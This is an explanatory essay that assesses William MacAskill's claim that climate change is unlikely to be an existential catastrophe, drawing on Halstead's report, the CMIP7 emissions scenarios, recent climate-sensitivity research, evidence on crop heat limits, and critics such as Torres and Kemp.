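# William MacAskill's claim that climate change is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe

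## What did MacAskill claim about climate change, and on what grounds?

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. In 2022, while an associate professor at Oxford, he published *What We Owe the Future*, a popular defence of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity lasts, most of the people who will ever live are yet to be born, so longtermists worry most about events that would cut humanity's future short or permanently spoil it. In the book's sixth chapter, on the collapse of civilisation, MacAskill says he thinks climate change probably isn't such an event, even if people burn all the fossil fuels they can extract.

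The strength of this claim depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, the case that matters here is unrecovered collapse, in which industrial civilisation breaks down and humanity never rebuilds it. By this standard, a disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still not be existential. MacAskill stresses how quickly people have recovered from devastation. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, he records that Hiroshima had 357,000 inhabitants by 1955, more than either of the usual estimates of its population before the atomic bomb.

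MacAskill's argument in chapter 6 is mostly about the direct risk from climate change, meaning the chance that effects such as heat or crop failure themselves cause an existential catastrophe. Climate change also poses an indirect risk, because it could lead to an existential catastrophe by making something else more likely, such as a war between major powers.

### Burning everything

MacAskill does not expect the worst case, because clean technology and climate policy have both advanced. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), the long report that backs the book's climate pages, puts the most likely warming on current policy at around 2.7°C. But MacAskill also sees "a substantial chance that our decarbonisation efforts will get stuck", in a passage that the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) quotes at length in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*. Military tension between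 the big economies could wreck international cooperation, a single region that refuses to cooperate could keep emissions going for a long time, or technology could stagnate before full decarbonisation is possible. He puts each of these risks at around one in three.

Schliesser finds it odd to treat the two risks as independent, since a world war would end cooperation and do much other damage at the same time. MacAskill's sentence doesn't commit him to independence. If the risks, each one in three, were independent, the chance of at least one would be five in nine, and the chance of both one in nine. If they always came together, both figures would be one in three, so decarbonisation would be less likely to get stuck at all, but three times as likely to get stuck for both reasons at once. Either way, MacAskill gives decarbonisation a large chance of getting stuck, though his critics call him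 complacent about the climate.

Even if progress stalled, the world would still be a long way from burning all its recoverable fossil fuels, by which MacAskill means the coal, oil and gas that people could actually extract, not everything in the ground. Some earlier researchers assumed that fossil fuels still held 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, mostly as coal. Halstead estimates that 1 to 3 trillion tonnes are recoverable, and he struggles to describe a plausible scenario in which all of it burns. Coal extraction would have to improve a great deal, using methods that nobody in the energy business now talks about, while low-carbon technology slowed dramatically despite existing policy support.

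Halstead estimated the resulting warming using a relationship from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Each trillion tonnes of carbon adds about 1.65°C, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 1 and 2.3°C. Three trillion tonnes therefore adds about 5°C. Halstead raised this by a quarter to 6.2°C to allow for other greenhouse gases, then added the roughly 1°C of warming that has already happened, for a total of a little over 7°C. Using the top of the IPCC's range gives about 9.6°C, which appears to be how the book arrives at "seven to ten degrees". Using the bottom gives less than 5°C, so MacAskill's range covers the hotter half of the possibilities. The IPCC also has less confidence in the relationship beyond the first trillion tonnes.

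MacAskill writes that "we just do not know" what a world more than seven degrees warmer would be like, because most research covers less than five degrees. He does not doubt that severe heat stress and drought would hit many poor farming countries in the tropics, and that outdoor work there would become increasingly difficult. He calls this a "colossal injustice" because these countries have done least to cause the problem. Schliesser complains that MacAskill is so occupied with the risk of collapse that he writes nothing further in the book about climate justice, such as a discussion of reparations.

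MacAskill writes of seven to ten degrees of warming that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". He argues that temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics, frozen land at high latitudes would become available, farmers could adapt, and rich countries could cope with the heat. In the notes he cites an IPCC finding that five degrees of local warming has close to no effect on crop yields in temperate regions, and he adds that yields of the major food crops have doubled or tripled in sixty years. The IPCC finding covers only five degrees, well short of the seven to ten at which he is trying to rule out collapse.

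MacAskill finds it "hard to see" how warming could lead "directly" to collapse. This means only that he has found no route to collapse, which is a weaker claim than that none exists. The word "directly" also excludes routes through war or political breakdown. In a note, he accepts that climate change could be a stressor but describes its effect on conflict as very controversial. He says most conflict researchers think it is a small driver compared with state capacity and economic growth.

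He also considers feedbacks that could push temperatures higher still. One is a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet would heat up until the oceans evaporated. MacAskill cites modellers who, on the most alarmist assumptions they could make, found the climate close to this point at 3,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration to about 1,600 parts per million. A break-up of low-lying cloud is harder to dismiss, because in some models it begins at around 1,200 parts per million and adds a further 8°C.

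The book's most notorious number, fifteen degrees of warming, is almost certainly the sum of seven and eight. MacAskill's "best guess" is that farming would remain possible even then, since "the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions". This guess applies to a world in which people have burned all the fossil fuels they can extract and the cloud models have also proved right. Readers who saw the sentence on its own took it differently. A blogger, in *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), accused him of claiming that a fifteen-degree rise "would be acceptable". MacAskill did not claim this, though he may well be wrong about the crops, and his note on them deals only with the temperatures that kill a plant.

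### The case for leaving coal in the ground

MacAskill nonetheless wants the world to decarbonise fast, partly because the effects of climate change last so long. In an earlier piece, also called *What we owe the future* (2020), he named climate change as one of three ways people now can shape the long-run future, along with preventing collapse and guiding how values change. The *Supplementary Materials* to What We Owe The Future begin their description of Halstead's report by calling climate change "a proof of concept of longtermism". Unless people remove it, the carbon dioxide from a car journey today will affect the atmosphere for hundreds of thousands of years. Halstead expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century on current policy, and by ten metres over ten thousand years. MacAskill's best guess is that the warming itself would hardly fade over those ten thousand years,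 because the slow response of the ice sheets would roughly cancel the effect of falling greenhouse gas levels. Climate change also shows that people can make progress on such long-term problems when enough of them care.

MacAskill has another reason for concern about burning coal, and it would hold even if carbon dioxide caused no warming. If a nuclear war or a pandemic destroyed industrial civilisation, survivors trying to rebuild it would need easily accessible coal, which people today are using up. Coal powered the early stages of industry in nearly every country that has industrialised, with exceptions including Argentina, Brazil and the Philippines.

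A good deal of surface coal is left. According to an estimate in MacAskill's notes, the coal in a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, contains about 24 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The whole world used 44 exajoules between 1800 and 1850. Global surface coal reserves came to about 7,800 exajoules in 2010, slightly more than the roughly 7,400 that humanity got from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. That was enough energy to industrialize once more from the early steam age to roughly the level of 1980. Survivors might get less, because reserve figures cover coal that modern surface mines can work, and people with picks and shovels would reach less of it.

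One more recovery may not be enough either, because a rebuilt civilisation could itself collapse. In the notes, MacAskill illustrates this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a civilisation at our level of technology has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, and gives the remaining 10% to a gloomier view on which the chance is 40%. Overall, that person puts the chance of collapse at about 5%. If civilisation then collapses, their confidence in the gloomier view should rise from 10% to about 82%, and their estimate of the chance that a rebuilt civilisation would also collapse should be about 33%. MacAskill warns that more realistic starting assumptions would give a less extreme result. It is still plausible that a civilisation that has collapsed once is more likely to collapse again, and the second set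 of survivors could find the easily accessible coal gone.

MacAskill is also not confident that the world will decarbonise completely. About 27% of emissions come from uses that are hard to replace, such as burning coal for the high-temperature heat needed to make cement and steel. Hydrogen or ammonia might eventually replace coal for this purpose, but he thinks it is unclear how far these technologies will progress.

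### Who checked the chapter

MacAskill is not a climate scientist, and he relied on people who know the subject better. Halstead, then a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation, did the warming calculation and wrote the report, which covers emissions, climate sensitivity and damage. He built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk is of the same order of magnitude, and he treats 1 in 1,000 as about the most he could justify, though he stresses how little research there is. The published version of the report mentions the US Senate's passage of the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, the month the book appeared, so MacAskill must have worked from earlier drafts.

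The book's supplementary materials also include a study by Good Judgment, a company that puts questions to "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. They answered 22 questions about the long-term risk of climate change, on topics including future emissions, deaths from severe weather, cereal yields, the Amazon, the cost of solar power and the risk of extinction.

MacAskill's acknowledgements list 30 scientists and a research group as having advised on climate. Émile P. Torres (2022) reported writing to all the scientists, and alleged that MacAskill had never consulted five of the people he thanked. The allegation appeared in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2022.

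The reply, *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2022), is signed only "John", but it mentions "my report on climate change" and a former job at the charity Founders Pledge, which identify the writer as Halstead. He wrote that the team had consulted around 106 experts for the book as a whole, including four of the disputed five. The fifth had been asked but had no time to give feedback, and the acknowledgements credited that person by mistake. The team promised to fix this in later editions. Halstead was especially angry that the *Bulletin* had put the allegation to the team before publication, heard this answer, and then printed and tweeted the allegation anyway. The magazine attached an editor's note to the article but declined to issue a correction, on the ground that the note gave readers balance.

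The count of four out of five is the team's own, although Halstead offered the editor evidence for it. Some independent support came from Matt Burgess, an environmental studies professor at the University of Colorado Boulder and a fellow of its research institute CIRES, who had reviewed the passage on emissions and described doing so in a Twitter thread. The thread's writer links to a paper on slowing economic growth as his own work, and Burgess is its lead author. He wrote that he had known he was checking a chapter of *What We Owe the Future*. He thought MacAskill had represented the field's view of plausible emissions well in the space available, and that hardly anyone would dispute how improbable the burn-everything scenario is. He had ignored Torres's request for comment because it dwelt on the fifteen-degree sentence and looked to him like an attempt to catch someone out. But he did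 not defend that sentence, and wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge whether MacAskill had read the crop research correctly.

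## How likely is extreme warming?

How hot the planet gets depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and how strongly the climate responds. All three are uncertain, and warming could exceed the central estimate by more than it could fall short of it. MacAskill wants to rule out collapse even in very hot worlds, so the probability of extreme warming is important to his case.

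Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A doubling traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the planet warms until it radiates that much more heat back to space. If it radiates an extra 1.33 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, sensitivity is 3°C. If that figure could be wrong by half a watt either way, sensitivity could be as low as 2.2°C (at 1.83 watts) or as high as 4.8°C (at 0.83 watts), so the uncertainty extends further above 3°C than below it.

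More data will not quickly rule out extreme warming. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated what scientists could learn from future measurements of air temperature and ocean heat. They could estimate a low climate sensitivity precisely by the end of the century, but they still could not estimate a high one efficiently after 80 more years.

The carbon cycle can also raise the chance of extreme warming. Land and oceans now absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but warming may weaken this uptake, which would leave more carbon dioxide in the air and cause more warming. High emissions, a sensitive climate and a weak carbon sink would each worsen the effects of the others.

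### Halstead's odds and the 2026 scenarios

Halstead's central estimate of warming on current policy was about 2.7°C. He put the chance of 4°C at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. He wrote that, not long before, current policy had seemed to imply about 4°C, with a more than 10% chance of 6°C. In his 7°C scenario, in which people burn all the recoverable fossil fuels, he put the chance of more than 9.5°C at 1 in 6.

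Climate modellers have since replaced the emissions scenarios behind such estimates. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new ones in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. CMIP7 is the next round of a project in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. They dropped SSP5-8.5, the very high scenario of the previous round, because cheap renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends had made it implausible. Annual carbon dioxide emissions reach 55 billion tonnes in the new high scenario, about a third more than today, compared with about 126 billion by 2100 in SSP5-8.5.

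SSP5-8.5 was never a forecast. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, the climate scientists Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that its predecessor, RCP8.5, sat at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. RCP8.5 assumed a fivefold increase in coal use, and some researchers doubted that there was enough recoverable coal. Many people still presented it as "business as usual". The new current-policy scenario is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, but the three scientists attribute only about 0.7°C of this to progress in policy and technology, and the rest to correcting a starting point that was too high.

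The final emissions data for the CMIP7 scenarios came out on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran them through FaIR, a simple climate model. He used 841 versions of the model, which differ in climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle but all fit the observed warming. Full-scale models may give somewhat different results. Governments keep their 2025 policies in the medium scenario and roll them back in the high scenario.

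| | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | 2,814 billion tonnes | 3,820 billion tonnes |
| Median warming in 2100 | 2.9°C | 3.3°C |
| 5–95% range in 2100 | 2.2–3.9°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Chance of passing 4°C by 2100 | about 3% | about 14% (interpolated) |
| Chance of passing 4°C by 2150 | about 25% | about 60% |
| Chance of passing 4°C eventually | about 50% if emissions continue | about 95% by 2300 |

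All the figures are Hausfather's except the 14%, which comes from fitting a smooth curve to his median and range. The same method gives just under 4% for the medium scenario, where he reports 3%. Under the high scenario, he gives a roughly 20% chance of reaching 5°C by 2150. His range puts the chance of reaching it by 2100 below 5%, and the fitted curve suggests about 1%. The chance of 5°C by 2100 is even smaller under the medium scenario.

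Halstead's estimates for this century have held up well. The central estimate of warming under current policy is slightly higher than his, and the chance of 4°C is slightly lower. His very low odds for 6°C also look right, since even under SSP5-8.5, only a little over 5% of runs pass 6°C by 2100.

Each of these percentages assumes that the world follows a particular scenario, so calculating the overall chance of extreme warming would also require estimates of how likely each scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give these estimates. Some exist, but they rest on subjective judgements that the field does not share. The team does expect people to find the high scenario less likely than those in the middle of the range, but warns against treating the medium one as the most likely. They also accept that the real future may fall outside the range.

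### After 2100

Halstead's 5% is a fair summary of the risk of extreme warming this century, but a longtermist should also count the risk after 2100, which is larger. The planet keeps warming for as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero, and in both the medium and high scenarios they are still far above zero at the end of the century. This is why the chance of 4°C of warming on current policy rises from about 3% in 2100 to about 25% in 2150.

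The high scenario's 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide contain about 1.04 trillion tonnes of carbon, since carbon makes up 12/44 of the gas's mass. This is close to the bottom of Halstead's range for recoverable fossil fuels, which is 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and about a third of the top. His rule for converting carbon into warming gives a little over 3°C for this amount, close to Hausfather's median of 3.3°C.

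Even so, this would take more than today's proven reserves, which Van Vuuren and colleagues put at 2,866 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.8 trillion tonnes of carbon. Adding probable reserves brings the total to about 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon. The high scenario therefore needs some fuel that isn't worth extracting at today's prices, though prices and technology could change that.

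The team has also extended every scenario to the year 2500. In the high scenario, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180 and then fall to zero by 2250. If they hold at 55 billion tonnes a year and then decline steadily, total emissions after 2023 come to about 10.1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.8 trillion tonnes of carbon. The world would have burned nearly all the fossil fuel that Halstead thinks it could recover. Using provisional emissions data, the team estimated that warming would settle at around 6°C in this scenario and around 4°C in the extended medium scenario.

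Something like MacAskill's burn-everything world could therefore come about without the explosive growth in coal use that made SSP5-8.5 implausible. Emissions a third above today's would be enough if they lasted another century and a half. That still seems unlikely, because clean technology would have to remain uncompetitive, or governments obstructive, for generations while the damage from warming mounted. The designers judged the extensions only on whether they are physically possible, and included the high one partly to see how the climate behaves at the limit. They also left the effects of climate change on society out of all their scenarios. This omission matters most in the hottest scenarios, where severe damage might lower emissions by shrinking the economy or frightening governments into action.

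### When cooperation and technology fail together

The new scenarios offer a way to test how much Schliesser's objection about linked risks matters. He points out that MacAskill reports a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050. If the yearly risk stayed the same after 2050, a third world war before 2100 would be more likely than not. Given that risk, Schliesser thinks MacAskill's odds for technological stagnation look optimistic.

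In the high scenario, the two failures that MacAskill lists separately also have a common cause. Resurgent nationalism and regional conflict lead to trade barriers and the collapse of climate policy. They also keep low-emission technology from developing as it should, perhaps because the materials for solar panels and batteries become scarce and hard to trade.

MacAskill puts the odds of each failure at one in three, which allows a rough estimate of the chance of passing 4°C. Suppose that one failure puts the world on the medium scenario, both put it on the high one, and with neither the chance of 4°C is negligible. If the failures are independent, there is a 4 in 9 chance of exactly one and a 1 in 9 chance of both. The chance of passing 4°C is then about 3% by 2100 and 18% by 2150. If the failures always happen together, there is a 1 in 3 chance of both, and the figures become about 5% and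 20%.

Linking the risks therefore changes the odds of 4°C by 2150 very little, because a higher chance of the worst case comes with a higher chance that nothing goes wrong. The effect is larger for more extreme warming, with the high scenario's contribution to the chance of passing 5°C by 2150 rising from about 2% to about 7%. Schliesser is right that the correlation matters, especially for the outcomes that should worry a longtermist most. But on these assumptions, 5°C by 2150 remains improbable even if the risks are perfectly correlated.

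### What the newest research says about sensitivity

Hausfather's model versions have a median climate sensitivity of 3°C and a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 5.1°C, in line with the IPCC's last assessment. A large 2020 review gave a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C and a 6–18% chance of more than 4.5°C, according to its authors' summary on Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research. Since then, some research has raised the upper end and some has lowered it.

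The most reassuring evidence comes from the Pliocene, about three million years ago, when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does today. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) argue that the period's warmth makes the climate look more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Recent reconstructions put the Pliocene about 4°C above pre-industrial temperatures, a degree more than scientists had thought, which taken at face value implies a sensitivity of about 4.8°C. But the Pliocene had smaller ice sheets, different vegetation and a different arrangement of land and sea, which concentrated warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. Warming there thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the planet heated up more than it would have from carbon dioxide alone.

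To measure the effect, they fed reconstructed Pliocene sea temperatures into five atmosphere models and compared the results with those for the pattern expected from a modern doubling of carbon dioxide. The Pliocene pattern amplified warming more than the modern one in all five models. After correcting for this, and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimate a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. A different statistical starting point raises the top of the range to 4.6°C. They also warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could set off some of the same cloud feedbacks in the modern climate. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) also derives a figure near 3°C from theory.

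Satellite measurements, however, suggest higher climate sensitivity. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it radiates, and according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, the gap has more than doubled in two decades, faster than climate models projected. CICERO's *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes a comparison of the satellite data with 37 climate models. The models with low sensitivity were worse at reproducing the measured changes in absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat.

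*Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data to estimate the transient response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The transient response is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming, but it is a better guide to warming this century. Earlier researchers had discounted the hottest models because they simulated more warming than thermometers showed. Gyuleva's team found that natural variability had held temperatures down during the decades those researchers used. After filtering out this variability and adding the satellite trends, they put the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

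In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) reports Gyuleva's summary that a given path of emissions should cause 25% more warming. Applied only to the warming still to come, this would raise the high scenario's median for 2100 to a little under 4°C. Gyuleva still wants other evidence to confirm this. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, told Aris he was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test of models. The satellite record used in the study covers only 24 years, and the temperature correction assumes that natural variability explains at least part of the mismatch between the models and the observed pattern of ocean warming. If the models share a deeper error, the method would be unreliable.

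Cooper's team draws on more kinds of evidence, which is a reason to give their result more weight. But it would be rash to rule out the upper tail because of that result while satellites keep measuring more heat than expected, so Hausfather's wider range is still sensible to use.

### Clouds and the runaway greenhouse

All these estimates assume that the climate responds fairly smoothly. The most worrying exception is the abrupt loss of low cloud that occurs in some models at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans persist because they lose heat from their tops. Greenhouse gases above them hinder this heat loss, and past some point the clouds could break up and let sunlight through. According to Halstead, this would add 8°C within years to decades, on top of about 5°C of earlier warming, and the heat would last for millennia.

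The new work on sensitivity offers little reassurance here. It estimates the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to less than 600 parts per million, and even a good estimate cannot rule out a threshold at twice that concentration. FaIR is no better for detecting one, because its versions are tuned to past warming.

Halstead was reassured because he found it difficult to think of a plausible emissions scenario that would raise carbon dioxide to 1,200 parts per million, from about 415 when he wrote. That seems right for this century, but the extended high scenario could reach 1,200 later. MacAskill's figure of 1,600 parts per million for three trillion tonnes of carbon implies that about two trillion would be enough, and the scenario passes that total in the 2160s. Burning carbon this slowly gives the oceans more time to absorb the gas, so the concentration might reach 1,200 later than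 that or not at all. Extreme warming by this route would also require the cloud models to be right and the world to fail to decarbonise for well over a century, and the probability of either is hard to estimate.

A runaway greenhouse is much less likely, even if it could start at 3,000 parts per million, the lowest threshold that Halstead allows. To reach that concentration, people would need to find and burn far more carbon than anyone now thinks they could extract. Halstead adds that the Earth has several times been more than 17°C hotter than now without a runaway greenhouse starting. The Sun was a little dimmer then, so the precedent isn't perfect, but the shortage of fuel is a strong argument by itself.

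## Could extreme warming end farming or bring down civilisation?

MacAskill's most criticised sentence is his guess that fifteen degrees of warming would still leave most regions below the temperatures that kill crops. He took those temperatures from King, Schrag and colleagues' *Climate Change* (2015), a risk assessment for the British Foreign Office. In its chapter on farming, the crop scientists John Porter, Manuel Montesino and Mikhail Semenov put the lethal limit for rice, wheat and maize at 45 to 47°C. But a plant can survive a hot spell and produce hardly any grain. At 30 to 34°C during flowering, it may make too little pollen and set too few seeds, so a harvest can fail more than ten degrees below the lethal limit.

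*Global crop exposure to critical high temperatures in the reproductive period* estimated that 15% of the world's maize area in the 2000s had at least five days above the critical temperature while the crop was reproducing. It projected that this share would rise to 44% by the 2050s, and that the share for rice would rise from 8% to 27%.

Porter and his co-authors looked at hotter conditions in three places under the old RCP8.5 scenario. With 4.7°C of global warming, the chance of crossing the flowering threshold at least once in a year rose from near zero to more than 25% for two kinds of rice in Jiangsu, in eastern China, and to 80% for a third. For maize in Illinois, it rose from about 1% to between 6% and 40%. Wheat in Punjab fared better because it can flower before the hottest weather. The researchers did not estimate how much grain farmers would lose in such years.

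All this concerns less than a third of the warming in MacAskill's sentence. Land also warms faster than the planet as a whole, and Halstead expects many populated regions to be 5 to 6°C hotter at 4°C of global warming. If the same ratio held at 15°C of global warming, they would be about 19 to 22°C hotter. An average July afternoon in central Illinois would go from about 30°C now to around 50°C, which is enough to kill maize. The heat would also be lethal to maize wherever summer afternoons now average more than about 28°C, including most of the farmland in India and eastern China. This calculation is crude, because the ratio may not hold that far, and farmers could grow crops in cooler months or nearer the poles. But if MacAskill meant today's crops in today's growing seasons, he is probably wrong about many of the world's main farming regions.

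Porter and his co-authors also doubt that farmers could move crops freely. Day length helps control when a crop develops, so planting it earlier or further north can upset its timing. Northern Russia's soils are poor, and ploughing them would release a lot of carbon. Breeders have little natural variation in heat tolerance to work with. Halstead is more hopeful, citing a study that projects the area suitable for farming will grow by 2100 under high emissions, with gains in Canada, Russia, China and the United States outweighing losses in the tropics. But that study doesn't consider warming anywhere near 15°C. The IPCC warned in 2014 that there may be a level of warming "beyond which current agricultural practices can no longer support large human civilizations". It did not say what that level is, but it judged the risk to food security very severe at 4 to 6°C or more.

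Torres showed MacAskill's passage to two researchers, whose replies appear in *Longtermists are an existential risk*. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, called the claim "complete nonsense", because even three degrees of warming would cause major problems for farming and for where people can live. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that ten degrees would expose billions of people to lethal heat and probably displace billions. He thought it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse just because some places could still farm.

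Lenton's reply doesn't quite address the claim, since farming could be in serious trouble at three degrees of warming and still exist at fifteen. Kemp's objection is stronger, because civilisation could collapse long before farming ended. MacAskill hedged more than Kemp acknowledges, but he did use the survival of farming to argue for the survival of civilisation.

### Harvests and heat below the lethal limits

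Halstead cites a study in which each degree of global warming cuts yields by 7.4% for maize, 6% for wheat and about 3% for rice and soybeans, assuming that farmers don't adapt and that extra carbon dioxide doesn't help plants grow. At those rates, five degrees of warming would cut yields by 15% to 35%. Halstead thinks that better technology could double yields over the next 80 years, so even a 35% loss would leave them about 30% higher than today. That may not be enough, because King and colleagues report projections that demand for crops will grow by 60% to 100% between 2005 and 2050. But part of that growth comes from rising incomes, so not all of a shortfall would result in hunger.

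Bad harvests in several countries at once could be more dangerous than a lower average harvest. According to another study that Halstead discusses, the four largest maize producers almost never all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year today. At 4°C of warming, the chance that all four do rises to 86% in any given year if breeders don't make maize more heat-tolerant. Halstead answers that these losses are measured against today's yields, and that yields will be much higher by then. This is a good answer about the total food supply, but a sudden shortfall can still hurt people who have come to depend on larger harvests. King and colleagues thought that even in 2015, a plausible worst case could treble the price of the worst-hit grains if governments and markets reacted badly.

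The most optimistic evidence about very high warming comes from Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), the study that accompanied MacAskill's book. Superforecasters gave a 55% chance that cereal yields in 2100 would still be on their long-run upward trend if the world had warmed by 7°C, and a 35% chance of yields at or below 5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 4.07 tonnes in 2020. These are yields per hectare, so they don't measure total food production. One forecaster expected that there "probably won't be much land left to cultivate", but that what remained would be extremely productive.

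Humid heat can kill people at temperatures that maize can survive. At 35°C and 100% humidity, even someone resting in the shade may die. King and colleagues estimated that people without protection in northern India, southeastern China and the southeastern United States would have a significant chance of meeting such conditions each year at about 5°C of global warming, and that the chance could exceed 50% at about 7°C. Air conditioning would save many people, but farm workers in poor countries can't easily move indoors. King's team thought that heat could eventually make some poor farming regions uninhabitable, forcing people to leave.

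Warming could also disrupt the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep northwestern Europe mild. If it collapsed, the lands around the North Atlantic would become cooler and drier, and the monsoons in India and West Africa would probably weaken. In 2022 Halstead reported a modelled chance of collapse of 1–5% for 4°C of warming, which he thought was probably too low. MacAskill expects temperate farming to suffer less than tropical farming, but a collapse of the circulation could damage both at once.

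### How one disaster could lead to another

In a 2022 paper, *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Lenton and others argued for studying such combinations and said researchers had paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more. In an account from the University of Cambridge, Kemp said that financial crises, conflict and new diseases could trigger other calamities and hinder recovery from a nuclear war. The team also calculated that two billion people could be living with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Such an average isn't lethal in itself, but many of these people would live in politically fragile places. According to the University of Exeter's announcement, the IPCC focuses on the most likely outcomes at the expense of the most damaging ones.

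In the chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) uses the Mayan city-state of Caracol to show why the state of a society matters as much as the weather. Caracol went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble. The other came when war and inequality had already divided the city, and it coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge the danger from temperature alone.

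King and colleagues describe how such a crisis might spread today. The Russian heatwave of 2010 and the Syrian drought of 2007–2011 contributed to unrest, along with food export bans, scarce resources and bad government. With much more warming, people might have to migrate in unprecedented numbers and overwhelm the aid system. Many states could fail around the same time, including some that now look stable. A desperate government might try to cool the planet on its own, and its neighbours might fight to stop it.

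Little evidence supports the later steps. Kemp accepts that the research so far links climate to conflict under particular conditions, such as weak government or ethnic division, and that nobody knows how the link would change in a much hotter world. Halstead adds that most research has dealt with civil wars, while a war between major powers would be far more dangerous to humanity.

Kemp also imagines how humanity might die out. In 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C, a hurricane strikes New York, and NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war and the nuclear winter that follows end the spraying, so the planet heats up by 4.5°C within decades. A modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory, and the survivors can't rebuild industry because the easily accessible fossil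 fuels are gone. Kemp calls this story speculative. Each disaster makes the next one worse, but all of them have to happen, so the sequence is much less likely than any single part. But the total risk would be the sum over many such sequences, most of which nobody has thought of.

Kemp finds some support for his pessimism in the fossil record, including a 2021 analysis suggesting that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. Halstead replies that no warm period in the last 145 million years coincided with an ecological disaster, and thinks the earlier disasters had to do with geography and ecosystems that no longer exist. Even if Kemp is right about other species, a mass extinction need not include humans, who can store food and grow it in new places.

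### Estimates of the risk

Halstead's very low estimate of direct risk is based mainly on physics. He thinks the most likely way for climate effects alone to kill everyone is a runaway greenhouse effect, and there is too little fossil fuel to start one.

His estimate of indirect risk depends on a longer chain of events, in which warming damages farming, hunger leads to civil conflict, and civil conflict draws countries into war with each other. He finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of a war between the United States and either China or Russia. A war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, is more plausible, but he thinks other causes would matter much more.

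Such an estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance of a war between major powers, climate change accounts for a hundredth of that chance, and one such war in a hundred permanently ends civilisation. The risk is then about 1 in 33,000. If both hundredths become tenths, it is about 1 in 330, which is above the 1 in 1,000 that Halstead finds hard to exceed. Nobody has data that could show which set of assumptions is closer to the truth.

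He also uses economic models that estimate the damage sector by sector, from farming to flooding, and add it up. These suggest that 4°C of warming would cost about 5% of the world's output. Models based on how temperature affects whole economies sometimes give about 25%, but he trusts them less. Both losses are small compared with the several hundred percent growth in average income that he expects this century. He accepts that the sector-based models leave out tipping points and conflict.

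Kemp's main objection applies to any method that assesses harms separately and adds them up. A drought, a financial crisis and a war may do more damage together than the total each would do alone. When readers of Halstead's report raised this point, he replied that every risk is either direct or indirect, so correct estimates of both already include the interactions. He also denied that society is very sensitive to mild changes in climate.

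Halstead's two categories do cover everything, but his numbers could still be wrong. His model of indirect risk is about war between major powers, while Kemp's scenario also includes failed geoengineering, disease and a planet too hot to rebuild on. Halstead agrees that extreme warming would make recovery harder. But Kemp doesn't say how likely any of this is. He writes that nobody knows whether climate change could spiral into extinction, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause of extinction.

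Other estimates are higher than Halstead's. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Good Judgment instead asked its superforecasters whether humanity would go extinct in a way that would not have happened without climate change.

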